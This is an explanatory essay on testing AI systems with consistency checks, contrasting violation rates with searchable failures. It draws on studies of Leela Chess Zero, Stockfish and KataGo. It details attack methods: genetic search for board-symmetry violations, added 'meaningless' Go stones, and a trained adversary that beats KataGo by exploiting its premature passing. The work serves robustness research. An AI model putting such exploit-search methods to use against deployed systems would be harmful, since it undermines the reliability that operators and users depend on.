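# Violation rates and surviving violations: why stronger AI models look consistent when sampled and still fail when searched

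## What is the difference between how often a model contradicts itself and whether it can be made to?

A consistency check is a rule that correct answers to related questions must obey. If a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester may never learn which. Researchers can apply the rule without knowing the correct answers, so they use these checks on AI systems whose answers nobody can grade directly, such as a chess program that plays better than any human or a language model that forecasts events in 2035.

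Testers can look for broken rules by drawing inputs at random and counting how often the answers clash, or by searching for inputs that make the answers clash. As a model improves, it may contradict itself less often on random inputs while a determined searcher still finds contradictions, some of them gross. This difference is hard to see when "consistent" refers to several quantities at once, as it does in everyday talk.

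### Rules that need no answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the idea with football. Suppose that, before the tournament, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing how good Argentina is or waiting for the final.

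Their general definition uses two conditions that a person can verify, P on the inputs and Q on the answers, chosen so that whenever P holds of some inputs, Q must hold of the true answers. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the football case, P is that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is that the model gives the second at least as high a probability as the first. For chess, P might be that one board is the other with the two players' positions swapped, and Q that the two evaluations agree. A violation is a set of inputs for which P holds and Q fails.

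The definition requires consistency "for all inputs", so one counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent. Proving that a model is consistent requires covering every case, which Fluri and colleagues note is hard for most properties of interest.

Software engineers earlier faced the same difficulty, which they call the "oracle problem", when they had no practical source of correct answers to test a program against. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes one response, metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a controlled way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Ready-made tools now do this for language models. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) restates logic problems in equivalent forms and compares a model's answers to each version. On a benchmark of 3,091 groups of related problems, six widely used models had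 inconsistency rates between 20.84% and 29.44%.

A violation proves an error only if the rule applies. Fluri and colleagues mostly use "hard" rules that always hold, accepting that they will find fewer faults so that every one is real. Automatic checks are often looser. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reviewers examined 967 violations flagged by software and judged 62% of them, on average, to be true faults. Some of the rest came from questions with several right answers. For example, David Bowie's relation to "Space Oddity" can be "singer" or "author", so a model that switches between them has made no mistake.

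Consistency checks can expose errors, but passing them doesn't show that an answer is right. An engine that scored every chess position as a draw would satisfy every symmetry rule for chess. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports that models with higher self-consistency tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes.

### Severity, rate, existence and search cost

Violations differ in severity, which is the distance between the model's answers and answers that would satisfy the check. For an event A and its opposite, Fluri and colleagues measure severity as |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|, so a model that gives 60% to both has a severity of 0.2. For several phrasings of one question, they use the largest gap between any two answers. For a quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest by a given year, they compute the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and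 the years and use (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 when each forecast is higher than the one before and 1 when each is lower.

The violation rate depends heavily on the severity threshold, so a rate quoted without its threshold means very little. In one chess check, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, 20.2% of random positions showed a gap above 0.05, but only 0.02% showed a gap above 0.75.

Let f be the model being tested, s(x) the severity of the violation in its answers to a set of related inputs x, and e a fixed threshold. We can then define three quantities.

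- The violation rate above e, under a distribution D, is the probability p that s(x) > e when the tester draws x at random from D.
- Existence above e, within a set S, is the yes-or-no fact of whether S contains at least one x with s(x) > e.
- The search cost of a method A is the number of model calls that A needs, on average, to find an x with s(x) > e.

Besides the model, the violation rate depends on a distribution D, whether violations exist depends on a set S, and the effort of finding one depends on the search method. If D consists of positions from master-level games and S of all legal positions, S may contain violations that never appear in D, so the rate will be zero even though violations exist. When D does cover every member of S, the rate also shows whether violations exist. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains this link for perturbed inputs, where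 the probability of failure is zero if no failure exists and otherwise gives the chance of encountering one.

Research on image classifiers uses different terms for a similar distinction. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) follows earlier researchers in calling performance on naturally degraded images an "average-case" measure and performance on images with small changes tailored to the classifier a "worst-case" measure. The term "worst-case" is somewhat too strong, because a search returns only the worst case it found, and a worse one may exist.

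Random sampling is the simplest search method, and the violation rate determines how many tests it needs. If each random test finds a violation with probability p, finding the first one takes 1/p tests on average. (Testing a pair of boards takes two model calls, but this arithmetic counts each test as one.) After 1/p tests, a tester has about a 63% chance of having seen at least one violation. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/p tests.

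Guided search can find violations with fewer evaluations than blind sampling because it uses severity to decide which inputs to vary next. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted one such technique, called multi-level splitting. The tester draws a batch of inputs, keeps the most severe tenth, copies them, and varies the copies at random while keeping each at least as severe as the least severe input kept. The tester then repeats the process with the new batch. This divides a one-in-a-million event into six successive one-in-ten events. With a batch of 100 and ten variations of each copy per stage, the search takes roughly 5,000 evaluations, where blind sampling would need a million. The paper aimed to estimate the violation rate accurately, but the method also produces violating inputs. The saving depends on near misses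 leading towards violations, so the method does not help if the inputs around a violation show no sign of a problem.

### A model with a trillion inputs

Suppose a model accepts 10¹² possible inputs, D is the uniform distribution over them, and the severity threshold is fixed. An improved version of the model then replaces the old one.

| | Old model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
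| Number of violations | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Does a violation exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Average cost of random search | 100 calls | 1,000,000 calls |

For people whose questions resemble random draws, the model now contradicts itself ten thousand times less often. But a million violations remain, so it can still be made to contradict itself.

The number of calls a searcher needs to find a violation depends on the search method. Suppose that a guided search finds violations in the improved model a thousand times more often than random sampling does. If its hit rate is then 1 in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 calls to find one. That is ten times as many as a random tester needed with the old model, an increase most testing budgets could easily cover, even though the published violation rate has fallen by a factor of ten thousand.

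The thousandfold advantage is an assumption for the arithmetic, and real advantages vary a great deal. In chess, Fluri and colleagues' guided search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. An advantage of that size would still require more than 100,000 calls in this example. The violation rate alone doesn't show whether the advantage of guided search grows or shrinks as models improve, so that has to be measured.

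### What a clean sample proves

If a model contradicts itself on one input in a million, a tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random has a 99% chance of finding no contradictions. The tester may then be tempted to report that the model passed, even though some inputs would make it fail.

If n draws produce no violations, a standard statistical rule called the rule of three lets the tester say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean draws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n, and any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. For 10,000 clean draws the bound is 3 in 10,000, which in the example above is compatible with 300 million violations. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes three million clean draws.

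Drug researchers rely on the rule because trials often end with no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide for medical reviewers, cautions that zero detected events cannot show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. Similarly, if a check on a model cannot detect most errors, the bound covers only the errors it can detect.

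The bound also holds only for the distribution that was sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule applies to subgroups too, but must then use the subgroup's own sample size. Suppose that 3,000 random chess positions produce no violations, and 60 of them are pawnless endgames. The violation rate over the whole distribution is then at most about 1 in 1,000, but the bound for pawnless endgames is 3 in 60, or 5%. There is no bound for positions that the distribution never produces.

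The rule does not apply to guided searches. Its derivation assumes independent draws from D, but a guided search chooses each input based on the model's earlier answers or internal workings. Ten thousand failed attempts by such a search therefore do not bound the violation rate at 3 in 10,000. Similarly, a search that succeeds on half its attempts does not show that the model fails on half its inputs.

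### Why bare existence says little

Asking whether any violation exists reveals little about a model with a huge domain, because the answer is nearly always yes, even before anyone runs a test. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so an engine that misjudged one in a trillion would misjudge 10¹⁶⁰ of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same premise about the program it attacks: "We know the victim must have weak spots", because perfect play is intractable in so complex a game.

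Webb and colleagues make a related complaint about formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that no counterexample exists. When a counterexample does exist, the verdict "not robust" is the same for a network that fails constantly and one that fails once in a billion inputs. Proving that there is none can take more computation than is practical for a large network. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody will train one that never makes mistakes, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell.

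They propose asking whether the violation rate is below an acceptable level of risk, instead of whether any violation exists. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue for much the same standard. They consider robustness on every input too strong a demand for practical networks, and think a network should instead be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over its inputs, because real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That is a fair description of weather, traffic or ordinary customer questions, but not of inputs that somebody chooses with a purpose. Against such a person, a low rate under D offers protection only to the extent that the exceptions are hard to find.

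So the useful question is whether someone can find a severe violation, one that people can recognise as an error, with a feasible amount of computation. This is narrower than asking whether any violation exists, and different from asking how often violations occur. The severity threshold excludes rounding noise. The consistency check makes the error recognisable, because a person can verify both P and Q. The limit on computation is needed because anyone could otherwise "attack" a Go engine by training a copy of it for longer. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the computation that their attacking program uses, in training and in play, as a main measure of success alongside its win rate.

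The effort needed to find a violation is still an awkward measure, because it depends on the search method. A successful search sets an upper limit on that effort. A failed search shows only that one method found nothing with the effort it used, and a better method may later succeed with a hundredth of that effort. Fluri and colleagues say of their own tests that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". They expect that in stronger models some violations may become so rare that only guided search will find them, and they leave open whether the important ones can be found efficiently.

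### How a game engine evaluates a position

Chess and Go engines make good targets for such tests, partly because an experimenter can strengthen one without retraining it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, both follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the core of that design, a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the expected result. The engine refines these initial estimates by building a tree of possible continuations from the current position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) sets out the procedure for AlphaZero's predecessor. Each look-ahead step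 starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same at each next position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average evaluation of everything examined so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so the bonus favours promising moves with few visits. The network evaluates the new position, and the engine uses the result to update the averages for every move along the path. After the allotted number of steps, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits. Papers call these steps nodes, visits, simulations or playouts. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 of them by default, and took its evaluation of the best move as its evaluation of the position.

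More search steps make the engine stronger because they correct the network's first evaluation of a move. The network may rate a move highly even though it loses a queen four turns later. When the search reaches the positions after the loss, their poor evaluations lower the move's average, and later steps explore other moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their network alone at 3,055 Elo and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, at 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman beyond about 128 steps per move, with its rating rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

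More search during play can also substitute for more training, at least for playing strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on the board game Hex and found that with ten times more training computation, he could cut the computation used during play by a factor of about fifteen without losing strength. This gives some support for using additional look-ahead steps to represent "a better model", but search and training may not remove the same contradictions. Every value in the search tree comes from the same network, except where a line reaches the end of the game, so an error that the network repeats across many similar positions can remain after averaging.

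## What happens when chess and Go engines judge positions that should be equivalent?

Fluri and colleagues measured how much inconsistency survives extra look-ahead by giving Leela Chess Zero pairs of positions that ought to receive matching evaluations.

### Four checks on a chess engine

An amateur player can verify each of the four rules they used.

- Forced move: when a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the outcome, so the evaluations before and after should match.
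- Board transformation: without pawns or castling rights, nothing in the rules of chess depends on direction. Three rotations and four reflections of the board should therefore leave the evaluation unchanged.
- Position mirroring: if White takes over Black's set-up and Black takes over White's, and the turn passes to the other colour as well, the result is the same position with the colours exchanged.
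- Recommended move: the engine estimates the result under best play by both sides, so playing the move it considers best should leave its evaluation roughly where it was.

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middle-game positions from Caissabase, a database of master-level games. All the positions came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 artificial ones, giving each side the same four pieces on random squares. For these boards, they recorded the largest gap that any of the seven transformations produced. They turned off nearly every source of randomness in the engine, so chance cannot explain the gaps.

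With 400 look-ahead steps, Leela was consistent most of the time. On its scale from −1 to 1, scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.05 for about a fifth of positions on the recommended-move and board-transformation checks, about 7% on the forced-move check, and about 0.4% on the mirroring check. They differed by more than 0.5 for roughly one position in a thousand or fewer, depending on the check.

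Under perfect play a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an evaluation of 0.3 reflects uncertainty, and a difference of 0.05 between two such estimates matters little. Some gaps are much larger. In one pawnless position, rotating the board changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. When an evaluation drops this much after the recommended move, either one of the two estimates is badly wrong or the engine has chosen a bad move.

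### How fast look-ahead removes violations

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of look-ahead. With a single step, which amounts to using the network alone, Leela was very inconsistent. The share of positions with a gap above 0.05 fell from 19.5% at 400 steps to 6.5% at 3,200 steps, and the share with a gap above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

When they plotted the number of violations against the number of steps, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line at every threshold. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to a power law,

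rate ≈ C × N⁻ᵃ,

where N is the number of look-ahead steps, C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly violations disappear. Two points on the line are enough to estimate a:

a = log(rate at 400 ÷ rate at 3,200) ÷ log(3,200 ÷ 400).

For gaps above 0.05, this gives log 3 ÷ log 8, or about 0.53. For gaps above 0.25, it gives log 6.7 ÷ log 8, or about 0.91. Each doubling of look-ahead therefore divides the number of gaps above 0.05 by about 1.4 and the number above 0.25 by about 1.9. In a post about the work, Fluri and colleagues describe a similar trend, with the inconsistency rate halving for every two doublings of search.

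Severe violations thus disappear faster than mild ones, but nearly eliminating them would still take far more computation. To reach one in a million, the rate of gaps above 0.25 would have to fall by a further factor of 300 from its level at 3,200 steps. If the trend held, that would take roughly 500 times more look-ahead, or about 1.6 million steps per position. By the same calculation, gaps above 0.05 would require more than a billion times more look-ahead.

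These extrapolations are rough because the published rates are rounded. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and a reported 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%. The exponent could therefore be between 0.70 and 1.11, and the multiplier between about 150 and 4,000. The line also may not stay straight so far beyond the data.

A chess player who commented on the post doubted that Leela was superhuman at these settings. Fluri and colleagues replied with an outside estimate that put a 2021 version at about 3,000 Elo on the human scale with 100 steps and 3,300 with 1,000, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter had also run a similar version of Leela on a modest home graphics card. That version found a clearly winning move in both positions of one published pair after roughly 12,000 steps, or a few seconds. A little more look-ahead can therefore fix a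 particular violation, but the power law still predicts a gap above 0.25 on about one position in 11,000 at 12,000 steps.

### Breeding bad boards

Those figures all come from random sampling. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues also tried a guided search with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on selective breeding. The search needs only the engine's evaluations, not access to its internals, and works as follows.

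1. Generate a population of random pawnless boards.
2. Have Leela evaluate each board and the same board rotated by 180°, with 1,600 look-ahead steps. The gap between the two evaluations is the board's "fitness".
3. Favour the boards with the largest gaps as parents.
4. Produce new boards by combining pairs of parents and making small random changes, such as moving a piece to another square.
5. Evaluate the new boards in the same way and continue, up to a total of 50,000 boards.

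Fluri and colleagues ran this search three times and compared it with random sampling at the same number of look-ahead steps.

| Gap in evaluation | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

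The guided search, which used a genetic algorithm, found fewer mild violations than random testing but several times as many severe ones. Random testing needed about 2,000 boards to find a gap above 0.5 between evaluations of equivalent positions, while the genetic algorithm needed between 200 and 500. The random sample contained no boards with a gap above 1.0, the difference between a draw and a loss, but one run of the genetic algorithm found a few.

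The genetic algorithm found fewer mild gaps than random sampling did, which is odd for a method built to enlarge them. This is probably because the two methods were tested differently. The genetic algorithm considered only the 180° rotation, whereas the random test of board transformations took the largest gap among seven transformations. If Fluri and colleagues kept to that procedure in this comparison, each random board had seven chances to produce a violation, compared with one for each evolved board.

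An earlier version of the paper supports this explanation. It reports random-sampling rates at 1,600 steps of only 3.7% above 0.05 and 0.01% above 0.5, while its figures for the genetic algorithm are close to the later ones. Going from one transformation to seven could account for the higher random rates in the later version, though I am guessing from the numbers. The claim, repeated in the post, that guided search finds up to 40 times more failures also comes from the earlier figures. If the guess is right, the factor of 40 is the fairer comparison, and the later table understates the advantage of guided search.

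The violation rate can also make an engine seem to have more separate weaknesses than it does. A genetic algorithm keeps reusing the boards that scored well, so many of its later boards descend from a few earlier ones. Fluri and colleagues report no step that removes near-duplicates. In a run of 50,000 boards, a rate of 0.5% comes to 250 severe violations, but these might represent only a handful of separate weaknesses. This matters little to someone who needs a single failure, but a developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong cannot learn that from the percentages in the right-hand column.

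### Playing strength and consistency

More look-ahead made Leela both stronger and more consistent, which might suggest that stronger engines are simply more consistent. We can test this with Stockfish, another superhuman chess engine, which can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older "classical" formula that human experts wrote. The network gives better evaluations, but the classical version can make up for this by examining more positions.

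Fluri and colleagues adjusted the look-ahead of each version until it scored about evenly over at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 steps. The neural version needed about 81,000 steps and the classical version about 4.1 million (though elsewhere they give 1.4 million). They then ran the classical version again with 81,000 steps, a setting at which it would lose a large majority of its games to the neural version. The table shows how often each version had a gap above 0.25.

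| Check | Neural, 81,000 steps | Classical, equal strength | Classical, 81,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the version with the cruder evaluation was more consistent on every check. At equal look-ahead, it played much worse, but on two of the four checks it violated the rule no more often than the stronger version. Playing strength alone does not predict consistency, because a weak engine can be consistently wrong.

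They treat the results as slight evidence that look-ahead matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does. The results for board transformations fit that reading less well. With equal look-ahead, the classical formula failed more than three times as often as the network, so the quality of the evaluation made a difference there.

The last two columns allow a rough comparison with Leela's exponents. About fifty times more look-ahead reduced classical Stockfish's violations by a factor of 2.8 to 10, depending on the check, which corresponds to exponents between 0.26 and 0.6. Even if the true number of steps was 1.4 million, none of the exponents reaches Leela's 0.91. The two engines' violation rates cannot be compared, because Stockfish reports a win as certain once it is confident enough, which inflates its gaps. Still, there is little reason to assume that other engines improve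 as quickly as Leela did.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about what such violations reveal. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Méndez and colleagues had tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations on every rule they tried. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got the same result. But those conditions included many artificial positions and a search only ten half-moves deep, which club players can manage. When they used positions from real games and searched deeper, they found that Stockfish became much more consistent and that every position had a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

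Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. Transforming the board can change this order, so the engine may explore different lines of play in two equivalent positions and evaluate them differently. The evaluations converge when the search is deep enough. They call this behavior a feature of how modern engines explore moves and conclude that consistency checks are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

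That conclusion is reasonable for a programmer looking for coding errors, but someone who relies on the evaluation at a given depth still gets a wrong answer for one of the two positions, whatever the cause. Martin and colleagues give an example from a Magnus Carlsen game, in which Stockfish searched a position to a depth of twenty half-moves and gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns. In the mirrored position it should have given Black the same advantage, but it gave Black 2.17 pawns, which is decisive.

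The finding that searching deeper can remove each violation is compatible with some violations always remaining. The depth required can differ from one position to the next, and an engine searches only to some finite depth. Any position that requires a deeper search can still produce a violation.

### Stones that should not matter

None of these chess tests can show that a set of positions contains no violations. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came much closer for Go by keeping the set small enough for a program to search almost all of it.

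In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and once an area firmly belongs to one side, another stone there is usually a wasted move. Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added either one such "meaningless" stone or a pair, one black and one white. These stones should not change the likely winner or the best move. After excluding unsuitable positions and stones, they had an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game.

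Amateurs often cannot tell who is ahead in games between superhuman programs, so Lan and colleagues used an "examiner", a strong version of KataGo with 800 look-ahead steps, to decide whether a stone was meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in settled territory and changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1. Because the extra stones might distort the examiner's evaluation too, the program also had it evaluate the move it had preferred on the original board, and used the better of the two evaluations.

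This test is less pure than the chess checks because it relies on a stronger engine, the examiner, as a stand-in for the truth. The examiner also lets the researchers look for two kinds of failure. A "value attack" succeeds if the target's estimated chance of winning is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board and at least 0.5 away from it on the altered one. A "policy attack" succeeds if the target chooses a sound move on the original board but, on the altered one, chooses a move that lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5 according to the examiner.

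A successful value attack also means that the target contradicts itself. The examiner's two evaluations differ by at most 0.1, and the target's first evaluation is off by at most 0.15 while its second is off by at least 0.5. The target's two evaluations must therefore differ by at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25. These evaluations are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the gap would be at least 0.5 on Leela's scale, which is twice as wide.

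Running the examiner on every altered position would be very slow. To avoid this, Lan and colleagues used a simple inequality. Write V(s) for the examiner's evaluation of the original position s, V(s′) for its evaluation of the altered position s′, and v(s′) for the target's evaluation of s′. A successful attack requires v(s′) to be at least 0.5 from V(s′), and V(s′) to be within 0.1 of V(s). It follows that

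|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The program already has V(s), so it can apply this condition after running only the target on the altered position. If the difference is below 0.4, the attack cannot succeed, and the program moves on without calling the examiner. This step removed more than 99% of the altered positions. The program also works backwards from the end of each game. A stone that would gain something late in the game would probably also have gained something earlier, so the program can usually skip it in earlier positions. Together, these shortcuts made the search more than a hundred times faster than brute force in most settings.

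The program tries the altered positions of a game until one succeeds or none are left. If none succeeds, that is close to proof that the set contains no failure of the specified kind. It falls short of proof because the backward shortcut rests on assumptions that hold in most positions but not all, and because the examiner can be wrong. It is still much stronger evidence than a random search that finds nothing.

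### What fifty look-ahead steps achieve

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different amounts of look-ahead on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. An attack on a game counts as successful if adding one or two stones to at least one of its positions makes the target fail. "Target calls" are the average number of altered positions the target evaluated per game.

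| Look-ahead steps | Value attack: games | Value attack: target calls | Policy attack: games | Policy attack: target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,016 | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 95% | 4,454 | 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 95% | 6,501 | 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 89% | 18,516 | 100% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 58% | 76,426 | 68% | 89,512 |

With one step of look-ahead, KataGo badly misjudged its chances in at least one position from each of the 19 games. With 50 steps, it did so in only 11 games. The other eight had no such failures among the positions searched, so look-ahead can remove all failures from a bounded set as well as make them rarer.

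The remaining failures also took much more computation to find. The value attack made 75 times as many calls to the target, and each call now took 50 steps instead of one. Examiner calls, at 800 steps each, rose from 41 to 42,974 per game. In total, the search grew more than a thousandfold, from about 34,000 look-ahead steps per game to about 38 million. A well-equipped attacker could still run that search, and it would still have found a failure in most of the games.

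The pattern is less regular for the policy attack, which became easier when KataGo went from one step to five, with target calls falling from 18,347 to 3,309. Lan and colleagues conclude that a little look-ahead does not let the engine recover from its network's bad suggestions. In one position, after 50 steps, KataGo had still not found a move that would capture a large group of white stones, because its network had given the move too low a probability for the search to explore it properly.

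The sample is small, and the tests stop at 50 steps. Lan and colleagues consider that enough for superhuman play, citing MuZero, a later DeepMind program, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 128. The engine may therefore not have been clearly superhuman when it failed.

The paper's abstract is also an unreliable summary of the results. It reports that two extra stones made KataGo with 50 steps play a losing move in 58% of games. In the full results, that rate is 68%, and 58% is the rate for value attacks, where the engine misjudges its chances. The abstract also states that 90% of the examples in a study with amateur players led the engine to an obviously inferior move, but the study itself reports something different.

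Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateurs. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and they accepted the remaining 10% after more thought and discussion. They then judged the moves from the policy attacks. They could see that the chosen move was wrong in every case when the target was a network without look-ahead, but in only 70% of cases when the target used look-ahead. This is because look-ahead tends to remove the crudest blunders and leave subtler ones, which are harder for an attacker to find and for a human supervisor to recognise.

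Lan and colleagues noticed in their examples that the networks gave too much weight to the most recent move, which in an altered position is often the meaningless stone. They therefore averaged the network's suggestions over two versions of the move history with different final moves. Without any look-ahead, this reduced the success rate of policy attacks from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The attacks succeeded more often against KataGo with 25 look-ahead steps, in 79% and 100% of games, so correcting the specific cause of a weakness can evidently help more than a good deal of extra computation.

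The Go engines also confirm that a stronger player is not always harder to fool. Without look-ahead, KataGo's network was by far the hardest of four to trick into a losing move, as its playing strength would suggest. But Leela Zero's network was the hardest to fool with a value attack, even though Leela Zero loses more than 99% of its games against KataGo when both use 800 steps. A value attack took an average of 37,533 target calls on Leela Zero's network, compared with 6,152 on KataGo's.

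Whether a search of a bounded set finds failures also depends on where the researchers draw the boundary. Lan and colleagues repeated some attacks on KataGo's network without requiring the added stones to lie in settled territory. With that requirement and a stricter threshold of 0.7 for a losing move, policy attacks had succeeded in 80% to 100% of games, depending on the collection. Without the requirement, they succeeded in every game, including some where the narrower search had found no failures.

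To win a game by exploiting an engine's failures in altered positions, an opponent must first steer the game into a position where the engine fails. Lan and colleagues had no systematic way to do that.

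## How can a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go engine?

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet beginners can beat the adversary. It wins because it has learned to steer games into certain kinds of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

### Training against a single opponent

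During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass on its turn, whereas the meaningless-stone attacks edit the board. Its one privilege outside the game is that it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, without access to the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on data from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

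The look-ahead also has to change. An engine that plays itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary should not, because KataGo plays differently. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's network on that position and samples a reply from the probabilities the network returns. On the adversary's own turns, the search follows roughly the usual rule of choosing the move with the highest Q + U. This method models KataGo well when KataGo uses no look-ahead, and less well when it does. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each position where KataGo is to move, which multiplies the computation by the number of look-ahead steps KataGo uses.

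The adversary's network starts from random weights, so at first it would lose almost every game against a strong engine and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish its entire training history, so the team could start with a very early version and move to a later one each time the adversary won more than half its games. After eleven versions they had reached the strongest network of the time. They then raised that network's look-ahead in stages, from 2 steps to 131,072, and required a win rate of 75% before each increase. The adversary's own network stayed small throughout, and evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

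Playing better Go than KataGo would not count as an attack, so Wang and colleagues looked for a circular pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and humans beat the adversary. Their adversary fit this pattern. A Go novice on the team beat it, and in a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at some disadvantage in those games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have helped much.

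### Passing too soon

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

When humans finish a game, they agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The rules that KataGo trained under leave most of these stones on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, and the scattered stones kept much of KataGo's territory from counting.

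The weak opponent beat KataGo without look-ahead in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247. After its last move in each of them, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by 86.

KataGo lost under rules that were common in its training and that its network receives as an input. Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it play under human conventions. The loss is therefore more than a technicality, even though a human could pass in the same position and expect the scattered stones to come off the board. The positions were not too hard for a neural network either, since the adversary's much smaller one predicted the results almost perfectly.

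The pass exploit stopped working when KataGo used 32 look-ahead steps. Wang and colleagues also added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo's ordinary strength hardly changed.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the rule in place, and the new adversary found a different weakness. To follow it, a reader needs to know how captures work. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its "liberties". A player who fills all of an opposing group's liberties captures it and removes it from the board.

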